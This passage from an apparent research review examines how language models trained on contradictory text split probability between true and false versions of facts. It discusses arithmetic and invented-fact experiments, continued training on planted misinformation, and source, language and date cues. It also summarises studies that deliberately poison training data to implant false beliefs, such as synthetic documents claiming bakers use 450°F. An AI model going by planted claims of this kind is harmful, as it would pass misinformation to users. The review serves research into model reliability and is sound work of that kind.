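A second experiment kept a single false rule but made it longer to describe. The rule added a number to a product, and the number came from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the one error in the corpus, its share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew, as the compression account predicts. When he counted every error the table could produce, the shares for the four table sizes were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the entries, which raises the correct solution's share on the narrower measure even without a preference for the truth.

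Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that models actively favour consistent falsehoods, because the readings below 50% came from the shorter solutions. A table with one entry is a consistent false rule, but the correct solution received 55.6% of the probability when compared with it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct. So models do favour the correct solution over some consistent errors, and it still isn't clear which properties of a rule decide this.

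### Errors the model can learn to predict

In a later control, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors fixed but changed how the program chose among them. The program picked one of ten offsets based on the last digit of a number in the problem, so a model could learn to predict which wrong answer would appear. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems that were not in their training text.

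The correct solution's share fell to 43.1% to 44.7%, compared with 54.5% to 56.8% for random errors and about 50% for one consistent rule. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6% to 49.2%. Predictable errors therefore receive more probability than unpredictable ones.

The models still favoured the correct solution over the particular wrong answer that the pattern selects, by about 65 to 35. Combining these averages for the model with 474 million parameters gives roughly 43% for the correct solution, 23% for the selected wrong answer and a third for other errors. A model that had learned the pattern and matched frequencies would give the correct solution and the selected wrong answer 50% each. The correct solution's low share may reflect a shift towards the false system or less confidence in the arithmetic, and Krestnikov says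 the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

A test on ordinary prose gives some support to the result for consistent errors. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made altered copies with fixed substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". Models trained on an equal mixture of originals and copies preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version. The experiment also used random substitutions, but these allow too many false versions to list, so that half can't show whether random errors lose probability in prose.

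### Winning more pairs as the ratio changes

An even split can't show whether a model exaggerates majorities, because it has no majority. Krestnikov varied the ratio of correct solutions to solutions that follow a consistent false rule, but only with the smallest model, and reported only the percentage of pairs in which the false solution won.

| Correct / false solutions in the corpus | Pairs won by the false solution |
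|---|---|
| 50/50 | 52.8% |
| 40/60 | 72.2% |
| 30/70 | 85.3% |
| 20/80 | 90.4% |

The figures for 40/60 and 20/80 count how often the model gives the false solution the higher probability, not how high that probability is. So although 72% is more than 60% and 90% is more than 80%, the figures don't establish the exaggeration that defines collapse. A model that gave the false solution exactly 60% probability on every problem would favor it on 100% of problems, and so would a fully collapsed model.

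The measured 72% therefore shows mainly that the model's preferences vary from problem to problem. Suppose a model's odds for the false solution are 1.5 to 1 on a typical problem, a probability of 60%. Raising the odds on every problem to the fourth power changes them to about 5 to 1, or 84%, and makes the model much more confident. But the model still prefers the same solution in every pair, so the measured 72% stays the same. Frequency matching and considerable collapse can thus give identical tables. The results do establish that the model prefers the more common system more often as that system's share grows, even when the less common one is correct.

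Krestnikov's share would directly show whether a model stays uncertain or settles on the majority answer, because a consistent rule produces only one false solution per problem. The paper reports that share for an even mixture but not for the unequal ones.

### Invented facts from unreliable writers

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, unlike a person's birth year. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used facts that a model can only memorise. They took a network of about 54,500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones. Simulated writers then produced paragraphs about these fictional entities. Each writer had a fixed chance of having any given fact right, and otherwise had a false version with another entity of the same type swapped in, such as a different country. Abreu and colleagues further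 trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs.

Sampling answers at a temperature of 1 gave accuracy close to the writers' own, as frequency matching predicts. Greedy decoding did far better. With 100 writers who each had only 20% of the facts right, it gave the correct answer more than 80% of the time. About 20 of the 100 writers agree on the correct answer to a typical question, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers, so the correct answer is the most common one.

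The gap between sampling and greedy decoding is good evidence against collapse. If the model had put nearly all its probability on the most common answer, sampling would have been about as accurate as greedy decoding, so it must have kept substantial probability on other answers. But sampling accuracy measures only the probability of the correct answer, averaged over facts. It doesn't show whether each wrong answer got a probability equal to its share of the training text.

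*Transcendence* (2024) proves that greedy decoding helps when errors are scattered. Suppose a writer picks at random from ten answers 80% of the time and gives the correct one the rest of the time. Random picks are sometimes right, so the correct answer appears in 28% of the text and each wrong one in 8%. As long as the writer doesn't always guess, the correct answer is the most common, and greedy decoding selects it. The argument fails when a shared error is more common than the correct answer.

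Abreu and colleagues also had writers write less often about facts they were likely to get wrong. When there were enough writers and they kept closely to the subjects they knew, the models were almost perfectly accurate, even though each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The ratio that matters for training is the one among assertions, so a common misconception can still be the minority version in the text if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject.

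*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* tests a wider range of ratios, from 2:1 to 100:1, with models trained from scratch on artificial sentences. The relative rate at which a model wrongly gave the common answer rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio. But the two answers belonged to different prompts, as "Year" follows "Happy New" and "Day" follows "Happy Groundhog", so the experiment doesn't measure how a model divides its probability when the same prompt has two answers. An error means that the model overlooked the word that distinguishes the prompts, which larger models did more often.

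### Training existing models on conflicting claims

Most other studies take a pretrained model and train it further on conflicting text. This takes less compute and allows for larger models, but the experimenter controls only the ratio in the new text. If the question is the capital of France, for example, the model has already read that it is Paris an unknown and very large number of times.

*ConflictBank* is the largest such experiment. It took claims from Wikidata, replaced one part of each to make a conflicting claim, and had a language model write supporting passages in the style of an encyclopaedia, a book or the news. It then further trained three models on 1.06 billion tokens each, with different ratios of original to conflicting passages. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options and no passages in the prompt. The table shows how often they chose the original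 answer.

| Original : conflicting passages | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen1.5 (4 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 54.4% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| 2:1 | 36.5% | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| 1:1 | 34.2% | 65.4% | 31.7% |
| 2:3 | 32.7% | 61.0% | 29.8% |

The pattern fits neither ideal frequency matching nor collapse onto the majority answer. The test records only the most probable option, so if every fact had the same ratio, the original answer would win almost always at 2:1 and almost never at 2:3 under either behaviour. In Llama and Mistral, most of the fall in original answers happens at 2:1, when original passages are still the majority. Going to 2:3, where they become the minority, lowers the rate by only another four to seven points. Qwen still gave the original answer 61% of the time at 2:3.

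One reason may be the fixed training budget. Adding conflicting passages meant removing original ones, so at 2:1 a model had read about a third fewer passages with the original answer. The fall therefore reflects both the contradiction and the smaller number of original passages. The figures also don't show how often models that no longer chose the original answer picked the conflicting claim rather than one of the two unrelated options.

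Many of the conflicts planted in *ConflictBank* were not strict contradictions. In one example, the conflicting passages about the actress Anne Hathaway say that she won a science fiction award, that she will win it in 2033, or that another woman of the same name won it. Only the first contradicts the original claim, because the other two are about a different time or a different person. The reported figures average over all three types. *ConflictBank* shows that conflicting text can weaken a model's recall of the original answer well before that text is in the majority, but it can't show how the model divided its probability.

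In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts. The texts ranged in style from forum posts to academic prose, and the false ones directly contradicted the facts, for example by giving Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the texts were false, and to above 55% when 90% or 100% were. The models' earlier training probably explains much of why they still gave the false answer less often than the true one when the texts were evenly split.

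Churina and colleagues conclude that false text replaces a model's knowledge and doesn't make it uncertain, because the proportion of "ambiguous" replies, which match neither answer, stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. This doesn't follow, because a model that gave Paris and Marseille a probability of 0.5 each would be as uncertain as possible between them and would never give an ambiguous reply. Churina and colleagues also found that preferences changed abruptly during training, after long stretches without change. But a count of which answer is ahead changes only when the two probabilities cross, so a gradual shift can look sudden.

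They do report one measure closer to a probability, the average difference between the model's scores for the first tokens of the correct and false answers. At the last layer, where these scores become output probabilities, each difference is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. The averages below are for a 36-layer model, shown alongside the values that frequency matching would give if only the new texts mattered.

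| False texts | Average difference in scores | Frequency matching |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 to +4 (late layers) | +2.2 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | −7.3 | no finite value |

At 90% false texts, the average corresponds to odds of about 90 to 1 for the false answer, although false texts outnumber true ones by only 9 to 1. This is the best hint in these studies that continued training can exaggerate a majority. It is only a hint because the differences varied widely between questions, and a few facts with extreme scores can dominate an average of logarithms. At 50%, the average leans towards the false answer, even though models gave that answer in at most a third of cases. The average probability could be much closer to the proportion of false texts than these odds suggest.

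Recording only which answer wins can also hide how close the two are. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per country, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In those 15, the true capital led by an average of 0.15 nats per token, compared with 18.4 after training on true statements. In the other 18, the false capital led by 0.30. If each capital were a single token, the false one would get about 46% of the probability they share in the first group and 57% in the second. A pass-or-fail test would pass the first group and fail the second, although the model is almost evenly divided in both. Tian and Rizoiu also warn that such a preference between two named candidates "is not the probability of generating the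 false capital", because the model may give most of its probability to something else.

Models' answers could keep changing after training on the contradictory text ended. In an experiment that placed false statements about countries' capitals beside true ones, models began their answer with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts. After 2,048 more training updates on text that didn't mention those countries, the number rose to 146. The ratio of false to true statements in the corpus can't explain this increase, because the later text asserted neither version.

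### The measurement nobody has made

None of these studies measures how the probability a model gives a version changes across the full range of that version's share of the training text. Abreu and colleagues come closest for invented facts, but the errors they plant are scattered. Krestnikov measures probabilities properly but mostly at even ratios. In the studies of continued training, the effect of the planted ratio is mixed with the effect of what the model already knew. *Where Knowledge Collides* also uses invented people, with two conflicting biographies each, but focuses on where the conflict is located inside the network.

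The missing experiment would train a model from scratch on text that gives thousands of invented people two birth years each, at ratios from 50/50 to 99/1. Some people would appear ten times in the corpus and others a thousand times. The experimenter would then record the probability the model assigns to both years for each person, using several wordings that were not in the training text. A model that matches frequencies would give each year a probability equal to its share of the person's mentions, while a model that collapses toward the majority answer would give the majority year more than its share. Separate results for each person would show whether an accurate average hides confident errors in both directions. They would also show whether the minority year disappears first for people with few mentions, as the capacity argument in the previous section predicts.

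### From small models to large ones

The preference for correct mathematics in Krestnikov's experiments probably won't carry over to a fact like the composer's birth year. The same rules of arithmetic apply to every problem, so correct solutions support one another. No rule connects a composer with 1871, and a model can store a false year as easily as the true one. If 30% of the texts repeat the same wrong year, the closest case in the experiments is the one where errors followed a consistent false rule, and there most of the models showed no preference for the correct answers. So for isolated facts like this, there is little reason to expect training to favour the truth beyond its share of the text.

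True claims could have an advantage over false ones when facts constrain each other. For example, a false birth year may conflict with the date of a first symphony or the age given in an obituary. Krestnikov tested something similar by adding checks that tied the false rule to other kinds of problem. The correct solution then won 60.5% to 70.9% of pairs, instead of about half, but the test did not measure its share of the probability. A large model trained on billions of connected documents could benefit much more from such links than these small models.

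The planted corpora are also far more contradictory than real ones. When half of all solutions are wrong, a model can learn to divide its probability evenly on every problem. On the web, most statements of a fact agree, so a model could learn to put nearly all its probability on one answer. It might then do the same for a rarely mentioned fact with a 70/30 split, because the corpus has too few examples for it to learn the exception. None of these experiments varies how common contradictions are across the whole corpus.

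Model size and network design add further uncertainty. In Krestnikov's tests on new problems, a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters assigned 51.2% of the probability to correct solutions when they were compared with random errors. A model of nearly the same size with the newer Qwen3 design assigned them 56.8%. The preference stayed at about 55% to 57% up to 3.08 billion parameters, with no sign of steady growth with scale, but the largest commercial models are far bigger and train on far more text. The small experiments are therefore better evidence about what the training objective permits than about the exact probabilities in a large model. They show that ordinary next-token training can leave a model divided between contradictory answers and has no general mechanism for removing a falsehood that the text asserts consistently.

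## How source, style and date cues decide which version is given

If newspapers favour 1871 and dictionaries of music favour 1872, as in the earlier example, a model's answer can depend on which kind of text the prompt resembles.

### A weighted average over sources

The probability of an answer can be written as a weighted average over the sources a text might come from:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(source | question) × P(answer | question, source)

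The probability of an answer depends on two factors for each source, which are how likely text worded like the question is to come from that source and how often that source gives the answer. This is a rule of probability, so it holds for any corpus, but whether a network computes anything like it is an empirical question.

Suppose that 70% of the texts are newspaper articles, and 98% of them give 1871. The other 30% are dictionary entries, and 98% of those give 1872. If the prompt gives no clue about which kind of text it begins, the two kinds keep their weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the probability of 1871 is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.69.

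Now suppose the prompt contains an abbreviation that is 20 times as common in dictionary entries as in newspaper articles. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the text is a dictionary entry rise from 3:7 to 60:7, a probability of about 0.90. The probability of 1872 becomes 0.88. With greedy decoding, the same model outputs 1871 for the first prompt and 1872 for the second.

Training rewards a model for using the source to predict the year. In the example, a model that ignores the source has an average loss of at least 0.617 nats each time the year comes up, while a model that always recognises the source can reach 0.098 nats. The model can only achieve this lower loss if the source is recognisable from the text before the year, so a newspaper's name at the end of an article doesn't help.

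Few real prompts are neutral in this sense. A question typed into a chat window looks more like a quiz page than a newspaper article, so the weight each source gets can differ greatly from its share of the corpus. A plain question could even produce the minority version if the texts that resemble plain questions favour it.

Developers can also label sources explicitly. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put a code, such as the source's web domain, in front of each training document. Users could then steer the output by starting a prompt with the code. But training with labels may make a model worse at identifying the type of an unlabelled text. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels inferred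 a text's hidden type less accurately from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. This could affect answers to factual questions, most of which are short and have no label.

### Formal text against casual text

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject of study and employer. Five texts in one style, such as a newspaper's, gave one set, and five in another style, such as a novel's, gave the other. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B further on these texts and then compared the probabilities it assigned to short, plain statements of each version.

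The model ranked the newspaper version above the novel version in 63.9% of tests and above the social-media version in 60.7%. It favored scientific reports over novels and social media by similar margins, and ranked them level with newspapers. It ranked correctly spelled text above misspelled text in 59.5% of tests. These figures are averages, and results varied widely by type of fact. The model ranked newspapers above novels in 80.1% of tests on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers.

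Pythia-6.9B ranked newspapers above social media in 77.3% of tests, and the preference was stronger in larger Pythia models. Two Chinese models tested on Chinese text had weaker preferences, at 57.2% and 60.1%.

Like Krestnikov's counts of pairs won, these scores show which version the model ranks higher, not how it divides its probability between them. Each version had five texts, so even a very small bias could decide the ranking. A model could score 63.9% whether it split its probability almost evenly on each fact or was nearly certain of one version.

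Ease of learning may explain part of the effect. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, without contradictions, it learned faster from newspaper-style and scientific text and ended up more accurate. One of their novel-style sentences starts "Once upon a time" and says that Paris "gave birth" to the person. Facts might be harder for a model to extract from sentences like that, regardless of what it has learned about the reliability of novels.

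### Agreement with other texts

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, that models favour text with features that usually go with agreement between texts. Newspaper articles mostly agree with other texts about the world, while novels often don't, so a model might learn to give more weight to anything written like a newspaper.

To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and started each group's texts with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some of the invented people, additional texts without a named source supported one group's version or the other's, in ratios from equal to 9:1. The remaining people had only one text from each group. For these people, the model showed almost no preference when the additional texts supported both groups equally. As the ratio became more lopsided, the model increasingly ranked the better-supported group's version higher, even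 though nothing else in the corpus supported that version for these people.

This is better evidence than the comparison of styles, because the two groups' texts differed only in the newspaper's name. The effect also appeared when the only cue was whether a publication's volume number was above or below 1,000. The preference grew until it levelled off after about ten passes through the data at a 9:1 ratio.

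The same method could override the preference for newspaper style, which almost disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support and reversed when support favored the novels 9:1. Agreement can therefore create and remove such preferences during further training. Li and colleagues did not test whether it also created them during the original training, which would require training a large model from scratch on altered text.

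Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, separated learning about a source from learning new facts from it. They took questions and answers about famous people and replaced each name with a random string. Other lines, each starting with one of two meaningless tags, paired each string with a name. The pairings always agreed with the questions and answers when the line had one tag, and never did when it had the other.

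After training Pythia-2.8B on this material, the researchers trained it on lines about new people, some with each tag, but without questions or answers. The model then answered questions about the new people more accurately if their lines had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear across 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. But when asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on lines with a third, unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one.

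*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as the model inferring a source's reliability from its earlier training data. If so, the inference seems to make the model learn more from the reliable lines, rather than affect recall. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's activations as it processed a question, the classifiers couldn't identify which tag had introduced the person, so the model probably wasn't checking the source as it answered. Learning more from the reliable lines would make the same version stronger for every prompt, whereas the weighted average predicts that the stronger version changes with the prompt.

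Evidence also suggests that the apparent credibility of a source matters little. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on thousands of synthetic documents that assert a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The models adopted the claims just as fully whether the documents attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but also made the documents more generic. Consistency and direct repetition of the claim mattered much more.

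This suggests that a famous name in a document has little effect by itself. It doesn't contradict the experiments with tags and invented newspapers, because all the new documents made the same claim and the models couldn't learn from them which sources were reliable.

### Truthfulness as a shared persona

A model would need a great many examples to learn how reliable each writer is separately. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models instead group similar writers, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, into a "persona". A handful of personas would then replace millions of individual sources in the weighted average. A model could use what it has learned about a persona on one subject to predict what its members write about another.

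Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, was further trained on truthful answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers on the other 20% rose from 39% to 74%. Training it on false answers instead reduced the rate to 10%. The questions were about unrelated facts, so the model couldn't have learned the test answers from the training answers. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement.

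Part of the gain may still come from a habit of answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues note is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a second set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered it to 31%. These results show that a small amount of training can switch a model between common falsehoods and accepted answers across many subjects, but they are weaker evidence that the model does this by representing truthful writers.

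In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on equations that each started with a token identifying the writer. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a writer using the true meaning would get 5 from 3 and 2, while a writer using the false meaning would get 1. Writers in one group used the true meanings at least 80% of the time, and those in another group at most 20%.

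The network then saw new writers use three operators and had to predict how they would use a fourth. It predicted a truthful answer if the writer had been truthful on the first three, and a false one if not. When the original writers were each truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group, the network gave false answers even for the most truthful new writer. The writer's token makes the answer predictable, as a digit in the problem did in Krestnikov's control with selectable errors.

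If the same thing happens with ordinary text, a source cue could affect even an isolated fact like the composer's birth year, because the writers who give 1871 may share a style with writers who are right about other composers. But the experiment explicitly labeled every writer, while a model trained on web text would usually have to infer the source from the writing itself.

### The language of the question

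Researchers have tested language more than any other cue on real disputes. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked models which country each territory belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. In one example, a model assigned Ceuta, a Spanish-held city on the North African coast, to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic.

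For territories with a clear controlling country, GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in the country's own language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. The gap was much wider for BLOOM, a multilingual base model with 7.1 billion parameters, which scored 71.6% and 36.9%. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, had a smaller gap than BLOOM, with 67.1% and 48.9%.

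The BLOOM figures may overstate the effect of conflicting claims in the training text. The test treated the country name with the higher probability as the model's answer, and a country's name is usually more common in texts in its own language. "Morocco" could therefore be the answer in Arabic even if the model had learned nothing about Ceuta.

GPT-4's written replies are harder to explain this way. When asked in Russian which country Crimea belongs to, it answered Russia but noted that Ukraine's claim is internationally recognized. When asked in Ukrainian, it answered Ukraine and called the annexation illegal. The model evidently had information about both claims in both languages, but the language of the question changed which one it gave as the answer. Someone who repeated the question many times in Russian might never get Ukraine as the answer.

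A description of the speaker also changed the answers. When Li, Haider and Callison-Burch told GPT-4 to begin its reply "As a UN peacekeeper", it answered Ukraine in both languages. Across all territories with a clear controller, this instruction cut the relative gap between languages from 21.6% to 10.2%, while an instruction to begin "As a citizen of" one of the claimant countries widened the gap to 33.8%. But the peacekeeper instruction created a disagreement over the Golan Heights. GPT-4 had answered Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, and with the instruction it still answered Israel in Hebrew but switched to Syria in Arabic.

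More recent models still vary by language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on the sovereignty of Taiwan and found that all but GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 took inconsistent positions in Chinese and English. Developers may train their models to handle such questions in a particular way, so these results can't be attributed to the original training text alone.

A model might also favour one country's view in every language because most of its training text came from that country. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) therefore distinguishes the influence of a model's main training language from that of the question's language, using East Asian disputes such as the one over Dokdo, which Japan calls Takeshima. Both affect the weighted average, since the training text determines which sources are included and the question's language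 changes their weights.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) varies the source directly by having models retrieve state media articles before they answer questions about territorial disputes. Answers in different languages diverged most when the models answered each question using only articles that the corresponding country's state media had written for foreign audiences. The articles were in the prompt, so this doesn't measure what the models had memorised, but it shows how far answers can diverge when each language has one dominant source.

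### Whether a cue selects a version or only changes the style

A cue might change how a model writes without changing which version it gives. In that case, a prompt that reads like a novel would produce novel-like prose with the newspaper's facts. Li, Cao and colleagues repeated their comparison with test statements written in the style of a novel. If style determines which version a model gives, the model should favor the newspaper version less often than it did with plain statements.

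| Type of fact | Newspaper version ahead, plain statements | Newspaper version ahead, novel-style statements |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 80.1% | 57.0% |
| Birth place | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| University | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| Subject of study | 63.7% | 83.5% |
| Employer | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 63.9% | 64.8% |

On average, the novel-style statements made no real difference. The result for birth dates moved sharply in the predicted direction, but the result for subjects of study moved almost as far the other way, so the statements' exact wording probably matters more than their style. In this experiment, style affected how strongly the model learned each version, but there is no general sign that it affected which version the model gave afterwards.

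Explicit labels work better. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, classifiers that read the network's activations just before the answer recovered the true result in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%. They recovered both whether or not the writer was truthful, and much more reliably than the result of an unrelated operation. The network apparently computed both answers and used the token identifying the writer to select one. Unlike a birth year, though, these answers could be calculated.

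The best evidence that cues select among memorised facts comes from date cues. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer changes from Real Madrid to Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only facts that the model recalled correctly for at least two years with different answers.

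They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the person's name in one prompt and copied it into the run for the other year. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's, and left answers from other years almost unchanged. A change of style would not have such a specific effect. The copied state was also more than a general representation of the year, because a year component estimated from other people and organisations reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect.

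Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, reached a similar conclusion by disabling parts of the network. They identified a few attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, that were active for facts tied to a year. Disabling two of these heads reduced Llama 2's average score for the right year's answer from 29.7% to 25.6%, and the model often gave an answer from another year instead. In Phi-3-mini, disabling one head reduced the score from 35.4% to 26.0%. Scores on facts that don't change over time changed by less than one percentage point. The low starting scores also show that a date in the prompt often fails to produce the right answer.

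This ability may depend on model size. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found internal features that respond to particular years in a model with 4 billion parameters, but only limited signs of them in one with 1 billion. Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts that put the year first, and they deliberately excluded facts on which the models ignored the year. Their results therefore show that a date can select a memorised answer, but they don't measure how often this happens.

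Dates are also an unusually favourable case. Real Madrid and Juventus are both correct for their years, and texts about football often mention the year, so the model can learn the connection from its training text. Many questions about changed facts don't mention a date, so the model has to default to one. The next section covers a study of this in OLMo 2. For the composer, a date in the prompt would help only if older and newer texts gave different birth years and the model had learned to associate each with its period.

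## Output probabilities on real changed and disputed facts

Researchers can't control how many texts assert each version of a real fact, so they need some outside sign that the texts disagree. Marjanović and colleagues used the editing records of Wikipedia and Wikidata to build DynamicQA, the first dataset of naturally occurring disagreements. Later work such as *Where Knowledge Collides* has reused its questions to test interventions inside the network.

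### The questions in DynamicQA

DynamicQA has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about changing facts and 694 about disputable facts. The static and changing questions come from an existing collection of trivia questions about Wikipedia subjects, such as who wrote the screenplay for *The Shining*. A fact counts as static if it has no recorded edits on Wikidata and as changing if it has more than one.

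For the disputable questions, Marjanović and colleagues started from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. They searched the articles' edit histories for reversions, where one edit replaces a word and the next puts it back. The two words became rival answers to a question, such as which ethnic group is most often lactose intolerant. To exclude vandalism and rewording, they dropped edits by anonymous users and pairs of words with nearly the same meaning. Human annotators then checked the questions, but agreed only moderately.

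Marjanović and colleagues asked Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, all post-trained models with about 7 billion parameters, to answer each question ten times. They expected the answers to vary more for changing and disputable questions. The table gives the average semantic entropy when the model saw only the question.

| Type of fact | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
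| Changing | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Disputable | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 |

The paper's abstract says that models show more internal conflict on changing and disputable facts than on static ones. These figures give that claim little support. In Llama-2, entropy is slightly lower for changing facts than for static ones, and in Qwen2 it is about the same for disputable and static facts. Only Mistral has higher entropy for both changing and disputable facts, and the increases are small.

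Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated the test with the original code. Their averages were mostly close to the original ones, but Llama-2's average for static facts fell from 17.7 to 15.2, a larger change than any difference between types of fact in the original table. In the new run, changing facts had higher entropy than static ones in all three models, by 0.2 points in Mistral and 2.2 in Llama-2. Dey and colleagues still see no trend, which is reasonable when one average can move by 2.5 points between runs.

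### Why these entropies are hard to interpret

The values are strangely high. Ten samples can form at most ten groups, so an entropy computed from the groups' shares could not exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Marjanović and colleagues use a different estimate:

SE ≈ −(1/V) Σ ln p(gᵥ)

Here V is the number of groups of answers with the same meaning, and p(gᵥ) is the total probability of the sampled strings in a group. Long strings have very low probabilities, so wordy answers raise the measure. Suppose all ten samples give the same year in ten different sentences of 20 tokens, and each token has a probability of 0.5. The group's total probability is then about 0.00001 and the measure is 11.6, even though all ten answers are the same.

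The formula also gives every group equal weight, so a model that has nearly settled on one answer can score higher than one that is evenly divided. If 1871 and 1872 both appear in the samples, the measure is 0.69 when the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and 1.97 when the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02.

Sampling also hides some of the spread in the model's probabilities. According to Dey and colleagues, the code samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds. A minority version with a probability of 10% then appears in only about 1.2% of answers, and the chance of seeing it at least once in ten answers falls from 65% to about 11%.

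A bigger problem is that the models got most of the answers wrong. Marjanović and colleagues report an accuracy of 7% to 13% without a supporting document. Dey and colleagues traced part of the low accuracy to a scoring error that roughly halved the figures, but the corrected range is still 12% to 23%. A model that hasn't learned who directed an obscure film will name different people in different samples, whether or not its training texts disagree.

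Facts the model hasn't learned could easily hide a real effect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has learned 20% of the static facts and 20% of the changing ones, and its probabilities on the changing facts it has learned exactly match a 70/30 split in the training text. This would add 0.61 nats of ordinary entropy to each of those questions, or 0.12 nats on average across all the changing-fact questions. Entropy on the other 80% could easily differ between the static and changing sets by more than that for unrelated reasons, such as how many plausible answers each question has.

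It is also unclear how much the training texts disagreed about these facts. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 changing facts have an edit count of only two, and that an edit may only correct an error or substitute a synonym. Many of the questions concern things that can't change, like the director of a film. Reversions are also weak evidence of disagreement, because a training corpus usually contains one snapshot of each Wikipedia article, and the model may never have been trained on a word that an editor removed within the hour.

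### When a document contradicts the model

Marjanović and colleagues then gave the models a Wikipedia passage with each question, either in its original form or with a rival answer. They call a model "persuaded" if it switches to the passage's answer, and "stubborn" if it repeats its earlier answer when the passage gives a different one.

Llama-2 kept its original answer despite the passage in 6.2% of static cases and 9.4% of both changing and disputable cases. The gaps were smaller in the other two models, whose rates for all types were between 5.4% and 7.5%. Persuasion rates varied more, with Llama-2 adopting the passage's answer in 78% of static cases, 61% of changing ones and 64% of disputable ones. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that retrieved documents work least well on the facts that most need updating.

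If conflicting versions in memory cause this resistance, a measure of conflict should predict it. But semantic entropy, one such measure, had almost no correlation (0.003) with how far the passage shifted Llama-2's distribution on changing facts. The number of edits was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27, so passages tended to shift the model less on frequently edited facts. All the predictors together, including popularity, explained only about 14% of the variation in persuasion.

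They also measured how much probability each model gave the rival answer when given only the question, which bears more directly on what happens to a minority version. For static and changing facts, the rival is a similar entity picked by a program, such as another director. For disputable facts, it is a word that a Wikipedia editor wrote. A model that retained both sides of a dispute should therefore give the disputable rivals more probability than the program's substitutes, but on average the models gave them less. This is weak evidence against retention, because the disputable answers can be any kind of word, while the answers for static and changing facts are mostly names.

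### MuLan and changeable relations

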